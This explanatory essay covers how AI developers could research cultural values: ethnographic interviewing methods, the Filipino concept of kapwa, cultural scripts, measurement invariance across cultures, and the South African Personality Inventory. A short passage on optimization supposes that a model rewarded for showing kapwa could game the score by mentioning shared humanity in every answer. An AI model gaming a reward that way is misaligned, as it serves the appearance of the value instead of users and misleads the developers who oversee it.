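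Interviewers need both kinds of question. A woman questioned as an informant may explain the rule that nobody in her village turns a guest away. If the interviewer then questions her as a respondent, she may remember breaking that rule one evening by pretending not to be at home, and what her neighbours said about it the next day.

People usually tell such stories only to someone they have known for a while. Interviewers also have to notice what a person avoids and how their own reactions steer the conversation. One person's experience can't establish what a community values, so researchers should use it to form questions for other people.

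### How much depends on the interpreter

Vincent Crapanzano, another anthropologist, objected in 1986 that Geertz, in his essay on the cockfight, attributed thoughts and feelings to "the Balinese" without showing that any particular Balinese person had them. A developer could easily repeat this mistake by writing "Kenyans feel that ..." based on one fieldworker's impression.

Two interpreters can also reach opposite conclusions. Margaret Mead described adolescence in Samoa as relaxed in *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928). Derek Freeman, who had worked elsewhere in the islands, argued in 1983 that she was badly wrong. Vaioleti (2006), in *Talanoa Research Methodology*, follows Freeman and writes that young women misinformed Mead in retaliation for insensitive questions. Later scholars, notably Paul Shankman, have disputed that anyone hoaxed her. It is still hard to know how far to trust either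 account.

Researchers from the community know the language and notice things a foreigner would miss, but they may take the most important things for granted, and they have their own position in local quarrels. A mixed team is often better, because an outsider can ask why everyone lowers their voice when a particular uncle walks in, and an insider can correct the outsider's explanation.

Another check is to have several people code the same notes separately. If two coders disagree about whether an incident was a breach of respect, the incident deserves another look. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because coders who trained together may make the same mistake.

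Return visits address that weakness. The psychologist Rogelia Pe-Pua, who had studied Filipinos returning from Hawaii, went back to her research sites a year later and presented her findings in Ilocano, the local language, before submitting them to her university. The discussions cleared up points that had puzzled her during the analysis. But people may be too polite to tell a visitor she is wrong, so it helps to present two rival interpretations and ask which is closer. These steps don't guarantee a correct account, but they give others a chance to find errors.

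### Methods that change who asks the questions

Anthropology's history raises another objection. Schmer-Galunder writes that the discipline developed its most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration, by classifying peoples and making their customs understandable to outside authorities. A technology company that sends fieldworkers to collect a community's values might look similar. More sensitive fieldworkers wouldn't be enough, because the company would still choose the questions and decide what the answers meant.

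Researchers in the Philippines, the Pacific and Australia have responded by basing their methods on the ways people there already talk to each other. Pe-Pua, in *From Decolonizing Psychology to the Development of a Cross-Indigenous Perspective in Methodology*, traces the Filipino methods back to 1975, when a postgraduate student named Carmen Santiago wanted to know what village men meant by *pagkalalaki*, roughly manhood. She arrived without a questionnaire or a detailed plan. She joined groups at the benches outside a local shop, because people might have thought she was trying to seduce the men if she interviewed them alone. She asked what *pagkalalaki* was and based her next questions on their answers. A fixed list of questions would have felt like an interrogation, and in a small town later participants might have memorized their replies in advance.

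This way of asking is called *pagtatanong-tanong*. The word comes from *tanong*, "question", and the repetition suggests a casual manner, although the person asking is determined to find out. Participants help decide where the conversation goes and how long it lasts. They may ask the researcher as many questions as they like, and the researcher should answer. Pe-Pua argues that the quality of the answers depends on the relationship between researcher and participant, so researchers should build mutual trust before relying on what they hear. She has also used the method with Korean, Japanese and Hawaiian participants.

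*Talanoa* is a Pacific practice of open conversation. In Tongan, *tala* means to tell or ask and *noa* means ordinary or nothing in particular. A researcher on a long-running study of Pacific families in Auckland told Vaioleti that she began by helping mothers with their chores and chatting about their day. Once they accepted her, the information she needed usually came out in their stories without her having to ask directly. In a group, participants challenge or confirm one another's stories. Talanoa also creates obligations, because people who give their time and knowledge expect the researcher to use both well, and the relationship continues after the project ends.

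Aboriginal people in Australia call an informal exchange of news and stories a yarn. Bessarab and Ng'andu (2010), in *Yarning About Yarning as a Legitimate Method in Indigenous Research*, distinguish four kinds in their work in Western Australia and Botswana. The conversation starts with a social yarn, in which participants find out who the researcher is. Bessarab, who is Aboriginal, would name her parents' families until her host recognized a relative. She then signalled the start of the research yarn and asked permission to record. If someone began to talk about something painful, she stopped the research to listen, and the conversation became a therapeutic yarn. In collaborative yarns, the researchers discussed the work with each other.

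When participants seemed to wander off the subject, both women had interrupted to bring them back. Reading the transcripts later, they saw that the stories had been about the research topic all along. They had missed this because they were listening for academic terms and didn't recognize the participants' words for the same things. This is good evidence for letting people finish, and it is more persuasive than Vaioleti's general claim that talanoa produces more authentic information than other methods, which he doesn't support with a direct comparison.

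All three methods have drawbacks. Long conversations are slow to transcribe. Vaioleti accepts that talanoa is unlikely to give the same results twice, because people learn from the conversation and change their minds. He also doubts that researchers from outside the Pacific can interpret it accurately, which would rule out most developers' own staff. *Yarning as an Interview Method for Non-Indigenous Clinicians and Health Researchers* (Byrne, McLellan and colleagues, 2021) discusses a similar question about who may rightfully use yarning.

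Researchers can also use friendship as a trick to get data, which the Filipino critic Margallo called the "ethics of manipulation". Defenders reply that participants decide how close to let the researcher come, and that Filipinos normally seek friendship in their dealings with each other. That defense may satisfy a village hosting a student, but it is less convincing when a company pays for the visit. In that case, researchers should at least explain the commercial purpose before the friendly conversation starts, as part of obtaining consent.

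### What Filipinos mean by kapwa

Dictionaries translate the Filipino word *kapwa* as "fellow human being" or "others". Virgilio Enriquez objected that the English word "others" sets other people apart from oneself, while *kapwa* includes both oneself and other people. The related word *pakikipagkapwa* means treating someone as *kapwa*.

Enriquez was arguing against Frank Lynch, an American who had identified *pakikisama*, or getting along smoothly with people, as a central Filipino value. For Enriquez, this was only a surface value and *kapwa* was the core. He and Santiago studied the Filipino words for social interaction and arranged them in eight levels. Kobayashi, Lavides and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Pakikipagkapwa Through Analytics*, summarize them roughly as follows:

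| The other person is | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider (*ibang tao*) | *Pakikitungo* | Being civil |
| | *Pakikisalamuha* | Mixing |
| | *Pakikilahok* | Joining in |
| | *Pakikibagay* | Conforming |
| | *Pakikisama* | Adjusting, getting along |
| One of us (*hindi ibang tao*) | *Pakikipagpalagayang-loob* | Mutual trust |
| | *Pakikisangkot* | Getting involved |
| | *Pakikiisa* | Full trust, being one with someone |

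Both outsiders and insiders are *kapwa*, so the levels describe how people treat each other as they become closer. *Pakikisama* is the highest level an outsider can reach. That may be why it impressed a foreign researcher so much, since he might rarely have seen the levels beyond it. People move between levels using *pakikiramdam*, a sensitivity to hints that lets them judge, for example, whether a "yes" really means yes. Pe-Pua explains that Filipinos' indirect way of speaking, which foreign observers had taken for dishonesty, often spares the other person embarrassment.

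Disasters and shortages are typical situations for finding out what a value term means locally. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Filipinos set up community pantries where people left food for anyone who needed it. When Kobayashi's team analysed discussions from five online platforms, frequent words included *tulong* (help), *bayanihan* (working together for a common goal) and *pasalubong* (a gift a traveller brings back for those at home). *Validating the Analytics-Based Model of Pakikipagkapwa* (Kobayashi, Lavides and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's follow-up survey of 329 people, more than half of them students. In the survey, 81% agreed that sharing posts about disasters and encouraging prayers and donations shows solidarity, and 76% agreed that bringing gifts back from a trip is a gesture of goodwill.

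These figures show that respondents approve of such acts, but not that they regard them as *pakikipagkapwa*, because neither statement used the word. The statements also did not describe cases where not helping would be acceptable. The survey is more useful as a list of situations to discuss in interviews.

We can learn more about the concept's force from how people respond to breaches. Enriquez noted that people may say someone who won't go along with the group will learn eventually, and may warn others to avoid someone who is ungrateful, but they regard a person who is *walang kapwa-tao*, without any regard for fellow human beings, as the worst of all. According to the Inquirer's *What it really means to be 'kapwa'*, someone who sees a person getting hurt online might comment, in Filipino, "Is that the right way to treat your *kapwa*?" The University of the Philippines' *Young adults face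 many personal conflicts* (2025) describes a study in which Filipinos in their twenties treated gaining at other people's expense as a moral violation and often understood harm through their own roles and relationships.

### Disagreements about kapwa

Filipino scholars disagree about much of this. Kobayashi and colleagues report the criticism that nobody can repeat Enriquez's analyses because he never explained how he did them. In 2008, Clemente and colleagues asked 47 psychology students to map how 13 Filipino values were connected, and no core value emerged. A later study gave 752 students in Metro Manila one of Schwartz's questionnaires, and self-direction ranked highest. That result is weak evidence against Enriquez because the questionnaire has no item for *kapwa*. Benevolence and universalism, which resemble parts of *kapwa*, also ranked high.

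The disagreement about who counts as *kapwa* is more important for a specification. Enriquez included everyone. Labor and Gastardo-Conaco (2021) started from how people use the word and found a separate category, *di-kapwa*, for people with bad characteristics who behave badly. Ordinary rules of conduct may not protect people in this category. Yacat (2017) found that a breach could end a relationship with an outsider, but not with someone considered "one of us". *Kapwa as Queer Inclusion* describes how Filipino families may respond to queer relatives with silence and treat them as invisible, which undermines the value those families are proud of.

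Some of these scholars may be describing an ideal and others how people actually behave. If so, both belong in the specification, but under different headings. A model that presented the ideal as fact would tell a gay teenager in Cebu that his family will certainly accept him because Filipinos value *kapwa*.

### A finished entry

The published research is enough for a draft entry. Suppose it is for an assistant that helps Filipinos with everyday questions about family, friends and neighbours:

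| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Recognizing another person as sharing one's own humanity, and treating them as an equal. |
| To whom it applies | In Enriquez's account, everyone, including strangers. In practice, some people exclude those who behave badly. |
| Typical situations | Helping after a disaster, giving food to people in need, bringing gifts home from a journey, settling conflicts between one's own interests and someone else's. |
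| Effect of closeness | Outsiders can expect civility and cooperation. People who count as "one of us" can expect trust and involvement. An indirect "no" may be considerate rather than dishonest. |
| Breaches | Gaining at someone else's expense, or treating a person as if they didn't matter. A breach by an outsider is more likely to end the relationship. |
| What outranks it | Unknown. Enriquez ranks it above getting along with the group, so group pressure is a poor excuse for mistreating someone. Research still has to establish how people weigh it against religious duties or their own plans. |
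| Disagreements | Whether it is the core Filipino value; whether it covers everyone; how families apply it to queer relatives. |
| Evidence | Language analysis from the 1970s, online discussions, and surveys with many students. Older people and rural areas need more research. |

The entry should include what is still unknown about the term, because a fluent model would otherwise fill in the gaps itself. Fieldworkers can also use these gaps to decide what to ask next. For example, asking about twenty disputes over loans, or over caring for elderly parents, would probably reveal a good deal about what people put ahead of *kapwa*.

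Suppose a Filipina nurse in Riyadh asks the assistant how to refuse a former neighbour who wants another loan. If the assistant had been given only the definition "shared identity" for *kapwa*, it might urge her to lend the money. With the full entry, it could ask how close they are and what the neighbour needs the money for, then help her write a tactful refusal that expresses concern. It could do this without scolding her for being indirect or telling her what a good Filipina would do.

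### Putting it in simple words

Most of a developer's staff won't speak Filipino, and English words such as "identity" and "solidarity" bring in meanings of their own. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka offers a way around this. She and her colleague Cliff Goddard have identified about 65 simple meanings that they believe every language can express, including "someone", "people", "good", "bad", "want", "know", "because" and "like". They use them to write cultural scripts, short statements of how people in a place think it is good or bad to act. A script for *kapwa* might read:

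> Many people here think like this:
> When I do something with someone, it is good if I think: "this is someone like me."
> If something bad happens to this someone, it is good if I want to do something good for this someone because of it.
> It is very bad if good things happen to me because I did something bad to this someone.
> I can think like this about all people.

The style is childish so that each line makes a claim a Filipino speaker can accept or reject, without impressive terms obscuring it. The last line, for instance, fits Enriquez's account but conflicts with the finding about *di-kapwa*. Translators can also put the script into Filipino and ask people who haven't seen the entry which word it describes.

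Critics doubt that the vocabulary is universal. The linguist Daniel Everett argued that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no number words and no word for "all". Wierzbicka replied that he had overlooked words with more than one meaning. She may be right, but her reply makes the theory hard to refute, since an analyst can usually propose a second meaning when a word seems to be missing.

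The script may also have lost the most interesting part of the concept. "Someone like me" describes two similar people, whereas Enriquez meant a self that includes the other person. A vocabulary that starts with "I" and "someone" may be unable to express that without separating the self from the other. Writing a script is also not a mechanical procedure, so two linguists could produce different ones, and the result again depends on the interpreter. Scripts are therefore most useful for checking a translation. The entry should keep the Filipino word and the stories that explain it.

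### Whether values can be extracted at all

Schmer-Galunder has a more fundamental objection. She argues that AI developers wrongly assume that values can be inferred from behaviour and turned into numbers, that these numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is a suitable target for optimization.

She argues that turning values into numbers distorts them because some goods have no common scale. For example, an equally useful place can't replace the one where someone's ancestors lived. The meaning of an act also depends on relationships and timing. She draws on the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's work on gifts, which must be returned later because paying at once would turn the gift into a purchase. Values also keep developing, while a number records them only as they were when measured.

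She argues against optimization because a system will find the most efficient route to a target, even if that route bypasses what people cared about. If a developer rewarded a model for showing *pakikipagkapwa*, with a second model scoring its answers, the first model could learn to mention shared humanity in every answer, even one about bus timetables. More is also not always better, since courage, to use her example, isn't the greatest possible amount of risk-taking.

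Schmer-Galunder's objection to optimization seems right, but her argument doesn't rule out writing values down. An ethnography is a written account too, and she says that thick description extracts and preserves values. She mainly objects to reducing values to scores and to giving engineers the authority to interpret other people's lives. An entry made of words, cases and disagreements avoids the worst of the reduction, but engineers keep that authority unless people from the community can change the entry.

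If she is right, a developer could still give the model the entry as background while it answers, instead of rewarding it for matching the entry. This would reduce the pressure to game a score but not remove it, because companies also train models to follow the instructions they read. The developer could use scores to catch failures, such as a model calling an indirect refusal a lie, but not to rank good answers.

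Some requests might be better left to people altogether. Schmer-Galunder accepts optimization for tasks such as planning routes or allocating resources, where "better" has a clear meaning. An assistant could help a family compare prices and book flights for a funeral, then let the relatives decide who should speak first.

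## Keeping the results comparable across cultures

A developer who has written an entry on *kapwa* for Filipino users and one on respect for Mongolian users may want to compare the two groups, for example to see whether a model suits one better than the other. The entries don't help much, because each uses its own concepts. A shared questionnaire gives scores that are easy to compare, but the comparison is valid only if the same score means the same thing in both groups.

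### Four levels of comparability

Researchers check this at four levels. Each level in the table requires the ones above it and permits a stronger claim.

| Level | What the groups must share | A claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | The value exists in both groups and means much the same thing | Kenyans and Jordanians both recognize a duty to parents. |
| Same structure (configural invariance) | The same questions go together | In both countries, this duty combines obedience with care in old age. |
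| Same unit (metric invariance) | A given rise in the value raises people's answers by the same amount | Young and old people differ more over this duty in Kenya than in Jordan. |
| Same zero point (scalar invariance) | People who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers on average | Kenyans feel this duty more strongly than Jordanians. |

Thermometers illustrate the last two levels. Celsius and Kelvin have the same unit but different zero points, so both show the same rise when a room warms up, but a room at 293 kelvin is no hotter than one at 20 degrees Celsius. Fahrenheit has a different unit as well, so even the rise differs.

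For a questionnaire, the average answer of people who hold a value at level $\xi$ is

$$\text{average answer}=\tau+\lambda\,\xi.$$

The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau$ is the average answer of people whose level of the value is zero. Two groups have the same unit if their loadings are equal, and the same zero point if their intercepts are equal too. Measurement invariance, in the full sense, means that people with the same level of a value answer a question alike, regardless of group.

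Suppose two groups answer the question "Should adults visit their parents every week?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Both groups hold the underlying value equally, at an average level of 1, and the loading is 0.8 in both. But the intercept is 3.0 in one group and 3.6 in the other, perhaps because families in the second group live close together and a weekly visit is no trouble. The average answers are then 3.0 + 0.8 = 3.8 and 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4. A researcher who assumes that the intercept is 3.0 everywhere will estimate the second group's level as

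$$\frac{4.4-3.0}{0.8}=1.75,$$

which is 0.75 units too high. If a unit is one standard deviation, the average member of the second group appears to hold the value more strongly than 77% of the first group, although there is no difference at all. Surveying more people would only make the false difference look more certain. Asking more questions helps if the others are sound. With three unbiased questions alongside this one, all with a loading of 0.8, the error shrinks to about 0.19 units.

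To test for invariance, researchers first fit a statistical model in which every loading and intercept may differ between groups. They then force the loadings to be equal, and after that the intercepts, accepting each restriction if the model still fits the data almost as well. The test needs several questions for each value. With only one, such as the World Values Survey's question about God, researchers can't tell whether a higher average reflects a stronger value or a higher intercept. A single question can still be useful for describing one country, but anyone who uses it to compare countries has to assume that the intercepts are equal.

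### Where false differences come from

Some people agree with almost any statement, some prefer the ends of a scale and others avoid them. If one group has more people who habitually agree, it will seem to hold every value more strongly. Reversing the wording of some questions helps, but negative wording can confuse people, as it did in an attempt to translate an imported personality test into Tshivenda, a South African language (cited in Hill, Hlahleni and Legodi, 2021, *Validating Indigenous Versions of the South African Personality Inventory*). Schwartz's adjustment for each person's average answer removes the effect of the habit of agreeing, but also removes any real difference in how much people care about values in general.

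Translation can shift an intercept too, since people agree less often with a statement if the translator chose a stronger word. It can also change the concept, as it did with the Chinese term for "immoral". Serpell (2022), in *African Cultural Models in Psychology*, gives another example from the Bantu language chiChewa, in which the four best candidates for "meaningful" might translate back into English as "significant", "profitable", "helpful" or "understood".

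The reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves partly by comparison with those around them, is harder to detect. A woman who visits her parents twice a week may call herself a dutiful daughter in a city where most people visit once a month, but not in a village where everybody visits daily. Steven Heine and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2002. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but comparisons of questionnaire scores didn't show it. When the researchers specified whom participants should compare themselves with, the expected difference grew. The difference was also larger between people from different cultural backgrounds who lived in the same country, and so had more similar neighbours, than between people in different countries.

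A test of invariance may not detect this. If people judge themselves against a local standard $r$, the average answer becomes $\tau+\lambda(\xi-r)$. When the same standard affects every question, the pattern of answers is exactly what a lower level of the value would produce, so the data pass the test and the estimated level is lower. In the extreme case, where the standard equals the local average, every group gets the same average score however much the groups really differ. Asking about particular acts, or naming the comparison group in the question, is therefore safer.

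### The South African Personality Inventory

The combined emic-etic approach builds a measure from local concepts and then tests which parts hold across groups. Its fullest documented example is the South African Personality Inventory, which measures personality, meaning how people typically behave, rather than values. For example, an untidy person can still think people ought to be tidy. But a team building a values questionnaire would follow much the same steps and face the same choices.

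The project had a legal motive, because South African law requires employers' psychological tests to be scientifically valid and fair to all groups, and most of the tests in use came from the West. *Exploring the Personality Structure in the 11 Languages of South Africa* (Nel, Valchev and colleagues, 2012) describes the first stage. Fieldworkers interviewed 1,216 people in their own languages, with between 62 (Southern Sotho) and 141 (Zulu) speakers of each. The team used interviews rather than dictionaries because some of the country's 11 official languages lacked good dictionaries and some had few words for traits. Participants described themselves and nine people they knew, including a grandparent, a friend or colleague from another ethnic group, and a teacher they disliked.

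The interviews produced 53,139 descriptions. The researchers discarded physical descriptions and purely evaluative ones such as "He is not good". They sorted the rest by meaning into 37 groups, then into nine clusters: conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, facilitating (guiding and encouraging others), integrity, intellect, openness, relationship harmony and soft-heartedness. A values project should keep the evaluative remarks and have the interviewer ask what the person did that wasn't good.

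Fetvadjiev, Meiring and colleagues, in *The South African Personality Inventory (SAPI)*, explain how the clusters became a questionnaire. The team wrote 2,574 short statements in English, mostly about concrete behaviour, and cut them to 571 after trying them out on students. Translators then put the 571 into the other ten languages and commented on any difficulties. As a result, the team removed 181 statements that used idioms or seemed hard to understand, 100 that ran to more than ten words in at least one language, and 40 that used abstract words for traits. They gave the remaining 250 to a larger sample and dropped statements that made the scores less reliable. They then swapped others until the answers grouped as similarly as possible across ethnic groups, which produced a final version of 146 statements.

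The sample consisted of 671 Black, 198 Coloured (the South African term for people of mixed descent), 104 Indian and 391 White participants, most of them students. All answered in English. Their answers formed six factors. Four resembled neuroticism, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness from the Big Five, the standard Western model of personality. The other two were social. One covered helping, guiding and keeping the peace, and the other hostility, deceit and picking fights.

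To check that the factors were the same in each group, the team compared each group's loadings with those for the whole sample, using Tucker's coefficient. For loadings $a_i$ and $b_i$ of scale $i$ in the two analyses, it is

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Researchers usually treat 0.95 or more as equivalent and 0.85 to 0.95 as a fair match. Six factors and four groups gave 24 comparisons, of which 19 reached 0.95. Three of the other five involved Black participants, the largest group, for whom the value for conscientiousness was only 0.85.

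These are good results, but they concern only structure. If every loading in one group were half the corresponding loading in the other, $\phi$ would still be 1, even though the two groups' units would differ by a factor of two. The team had also chosen the statements partly for how well they matched across these same participants, which inflates the coefficients. A fresh sample of 139 Black and 270 White students gave broadly similar figures, so the inflation was probably modest.

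*Assessing the Nomological Network of the South African Personality Inventory* (2021) reports the stronger test, which checks for the same zero point. Among 936 people, the inventory passed this test both between men and women and between Black, Coloured and White participants. Between ethnic groups, the measure of fit, which has a maximum of about 1, fell by 0.006 and then 0.002, within the usual limit of 0.01 at each step. On this evidence, researchers may compare the groups' averages. However, only 157 of the participants were Black, while 607 were White, and the researchers left out the 54 Indian participants because there were too few of them. They also tested scores that already averaged several statements, so a biased statement could have gone unnoticed.

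### What the South African team dropped

Removing idioms and long statements makes a questionnaire easier to translate, but local concepts are often most visible in idioms. A Mongolian team following the same rules might well have deleted *gai bolokhgüi*, the idea of not being a burden. The rules also favour traits that every group talks about. Hill and colleagues report that speakers of all 11 languages described people as caring or friendly, but only Afrikaans speakers mentioned being consistent.

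The inventory has no score for *ubuntu*, probably the best-known South African idea about people. Nel and colleagues explain it with the Bantu saying "A person is only a person through others." Fetvadjiev and colleagues argue that it forms a shared system of meaning, citing how readily all the groups recognized the social traits. That is plausible, but someone can be warm and helpful without believing that other people make them a person. A developer who wanted to write an entry on *ubuntu* would have to go back to the interviews.

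The inventory handled tradition and religion worst. Black participants had mentioned them more often than White participants in the interviews, but the two subjects shared one scale of four statements, two on each, while warm-heartedness got 12. The scale was also less reliable for Black participants (Cronbach's alpha of 0.57) than for White participants (0.75). When the team analysed the inventory together with a Big Five test, using data from 220 White students, a separate traditionalism factor began to appear. They discarded it because only two scales defined it and it might not have held up in another sample.

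The problem got worse when Hill and colleagues tested a slightly longer version of the inventory in Tshivenda (290 participants) and Southern Sotho (293 participants). They removed the weakest of the four statements on tradition and religion, but alpha was still only 0.44 in Tshivenda and 0.36 in Southern Sotho, so they dropped the scale from the rest of the analysis. For future versions, they suggest leaving the scale out, adding statements to it, or splitting it into separate scales for tradition and religion.

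A standard formula gives an idea of how many statements it would take. If a scale becomes $n$ times as long and the new statements are as closely related as the old ones, alpha rises to

$$\frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}.$$

To reach 0.70, the Tshivenda scale would need nine statements and the Southern Sotho scale 13. That is about the length of the inventory's longer scales, so the team may have included too few statements on the subject. Serpell likewise considers four statements inadequate for a subject that matters so much to African respondents. But if respecting custom and worshipping God are separate matters, lengthening the joint scale won't help much, and splitting it would be better.

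Other parts also changed in translation. In Tshivenda, the statements about staying calm didn't belong clearly to any factor, which Hill and colleagues blame on the translation. In Southern Sotho, those statements grouped with conscientiousness, which fits earlier research in which Sotho speakers saw self-control as part of being conscientious. Hill and colleagues conclude that the two versions can't yet replace the English one. The successful tests of the English version therefore apply to South Africans answering in English, and a developer shouldn't assume they hold for someone who talks to a chatbot in Tshivenda.

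Hill and colleagues also noticed that people in both samples mostly agreed with statements about good qualities and rarely chose the most extreme answers. They interpret this as going along with the group to preserve harmony. But the Tshivenda speakers mostly disagreed with statements about being arrogant or causing fights, which people who agree out of habit wouldn't do. Wanting to make a good impression explains their answers at least as well.

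### A Chinese inventory and a theory-led questionnaire

The Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory shows that a measure developed in one culture can work in others. Fanny Cheung and colleagues wrote the questionnaire from descriptions of people they collected from Chinese literature, proverbs and interviews. As Nel and colleagues recount, most of its factors matched the Big Five fairly well, but one, which Cheung's team called interpersonal relatedness, did not. It covered keeping harmony, avoiding conflict, adapting to the situation and saving face. Other researchers later found the same factor elsewhere in Asia and among both Chinese and European Americans. Western psychologists could have measured it in their own countries but hadn't thought to, much as Western researchers had missed the dimension that the Chinese Value Survey revealed.

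Local research doesn't always find something new. When Marcia Katigbak and colleagues analysed Filipino personality concepts together with the Big Five, the Western model covered them fairly well. The South African results lie in between. Among the 220 White students, Big Five scores accounted for 41% of the variation in the positive social factor and 26% in the negative one. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but probably not all.

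The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures something closer to values, and its designers worked in the opposite direction. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues started from six moral concerns they had chosen on theoretical grounds. They wrote 116 statements themselves and cut them to 36 in stages, testing them at each stage in places with quite different cultures. They began with the United States and India, then added Iran, then Ecuador and China, and finally 19 more countries, for 25 populations in all.

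Exact invariance is almost impossible to achieve across 19 countries, so the team used a method called alignment. It looks for the solution in which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal and only a few stand out. By a common rule, researchers can compare averages if no more than 25% stand out. With six statements per concern in 19 countries, each concern has 114 intercepts:

| Concern | Intercepts that stood out, of 114 | Share |
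|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% |

Atari and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare countries on every concern except purity, which calls for caution. The most problematic statement compares the human body to a temple. Loyalty passed by a single intercept, so some caution about its averages seems sensible too. The method also assumes that most statements work alike in most countries, which researchers can't check from the answers alone.

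The questionnaire clearly improves on the original, which failed such tests. But passing them shows only that people in different countries answer these 36 statements in comparable ways. The questionnaire still covers only six values and leaves out others, such as *qeirat*.

### Whether failing the test matters

Many well-known survey indexes fail tests of invariance, and some political scientists think the tests are at fault. Their main example is Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines World Values Survey answers about gender equality, personal choice, having a say in decisions and similar matters. In *Non-Invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) call the problem overstated. They accept that the questions relate to each other differently in different countries, but argue that this largely results from arithmetic and doesn't show that people understand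 the questions differently.

Suppose that in one country, half the population approves of divorce and the same half approves of abortion. The correlation between the two answers is then 1. In a more liberal country, 95% approve of divorce and 80% approve of abortion. Even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation can't exceed 0.46, because so few people disapprove of divorce. People in both countries may understand the questions identically, but a factor analysis would show a much weaker link in the liberal one. The same thing happens on any scale with fixed ends when a country's average is close to one of them.

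Welzel's side also argues that an index should be judged by how well it correlates with other variables. In a 2016 reply to a critic, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he complained that scholars who insist on internal coherence reject measures with strong and meaningful links to what those measures ought to predict. His team also holds that the parts of an index don't have to correlate with each other. Similarly, a family that owns land and a family that has savings can be equally rich even if land and savings are uncorrelated across households.

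Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject all of this. They point out that some forms of factor analysis are designed for ordered answer categories and estimate the attitudes behind the answers. In the divorce and abortion example, these methods would show an almost perfect link in both countries. They also find the case for treating values like household wealth weak. A drawback of that approach is that if the parts of an index needn't agree, their disagreement can never count as evidence against it.

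Their most important objection is that an index's correlations with other variables can't establish comparability across countries, because interpreting them already assumes the scores are comparable. If ten countries hold a value equally, but the translation happens to raise everyone's answers by 0.6 points in the five richer ones, average scores will rise with national wealth, just as a theory of modernization might predict. The bias would produce a correlation that makes the index look excellent.

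*Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, another response to Welzel's team, accepts that the standard test can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. But it uses simulations and the survey's questions on personal choice to argue that biased scores can still show the expected links. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and his co-authors answer both sets of critics with a mathematical proof that differences in averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

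The proof may be correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because showing that arithmetic can cause a failed test doesn't show that it caused any particular failure. The critics have the stronger argument about links to other variables. Welzel's team is right, though, that a failed test alone doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. A developer whose questionnaire fails should repeat the analysis with a method for ordered categories. If it fails again, the developer should find the questions responsible and ask about ten people in each place what they thought those questions meant.

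### Choosing a design

Anchoring vignettes are one way to correct for different standards. Respondents rate a few invented people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. In a 2004 study, Gary King and colleagues found that people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for the ratings of the invented people.

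For duty to parents, the invented people might be Rosa, who phones her mother once a month, and Daniel, who visits his mother every week and pays her bills. A respondent in Manila and one in Nairobi might both give themselves 4 out of 5 for looking after their parents but mean different conduct by it. The respondent in Manila gives Rosa 1 and Daniel 3, ranking herself above both. The respondent in Nairobi gives Rosa 3 and Daniel 5, ranking himself between them.

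The correction works only if respondents judge themselves and the invented people by the same standard, and if they all understand the stories the same way. For example, weekly visits may suggest devotion where families live far apart but neglect where they live next door. In research on values, the standard is also often what the researcher wants to measure. How severely the respondent in Manila judges Rosa is evidence of how strong she thinks the duty is, and correcting for it would discard that evidence. Vignettes are therefore best for correcting reports of conduct. When the subject is values, researchers should analyse the ratings of Rosa and Daniel directly.

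The other useful design is a shared core with local modules. Every group answers the same core of perhaps 15 or 20 questions, plus a module written from its own concepts. The core allows numerical comparisons, and the modules supply the detail a specification needs. To keep the core from becoming another imported questionnaire, researchers should collect free lists and interviews in every group before writing it, and translators should be able to veto a question while it is still easy to change. A question that fails in one group can move to another group's module instead of being dropped. Under this design, the South African team could have kept its idioms and included a full tradition scale in the languages whose speakers talked about tradition most.

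This will suit most developers better than a full combined inventory, which takes a long time. Nel's thesis on the South African interviews dates from 2008, and the 146-statement version came out in 2015. The costs below are rough estimates per culture.

| Design | What it can compare | What it tends to lose | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported: an existing questionnaire in translation | Averages, if it passes the tests | Values its designers didn't ask about | Several weeks; translation and a few hundred respondents |
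| Adapted: an existing questionnaire with local wording and a few local questions | Averages on the original questions that still pass | Concepts that don't fit the original categories | Two to four months; a few dozen interviews and a pilot survey as well |
| Combined: one questionnaire built from every group's concepts | Structure, and averages if the zero points match | Idioms, and whatever only one group stresses | Several years; about 100 interviews per language and repeated surveys |
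| Purely local: separate interviews and questions for each group | Concepts, described side by side | All numerical comparison | Three to six months; fieldwork and a local survey |
| Shared core with local modules | Averages on the core, if it passes; concepts in the modules | Detail in the core; numerical comparison of the modules | Four to eight months, plus the shared work of writing the core |
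| Anchoring vignettes, as an addition to any shared questions | Reports of conduct, corrected for different standards | The standards themselves, if researchers correct for them | Two to five extra questions per topic, with interviews to check that people understand them alike |

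## Asking what people want an AI to do with their values

Endorsement is a person's judgment that a value should guide an AI. Researchers have to ask about it separately, because people can hold a value without wanting an AI to act on it. Suppose a questionnaire passes every test of comparability and shows that most parents in a country would rather have sons than daughters. Many of those parents would still be angry if a chatbot that teaches maths encouraged boys more than girls.

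### Holding a value and wanting an AI to act on it

A person may call tradition important because she values it herself or because everyone expects her to. Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, measured the two separately. They asked 1,456 students in eight countries to rate how important each of a selection of Schwartz's values was to them, and whether their society expected them to pursue it or left them free to choose. From each set of ratings, the researchers calculated how far a student leaned towards openness to change over tradition, conformity and security.

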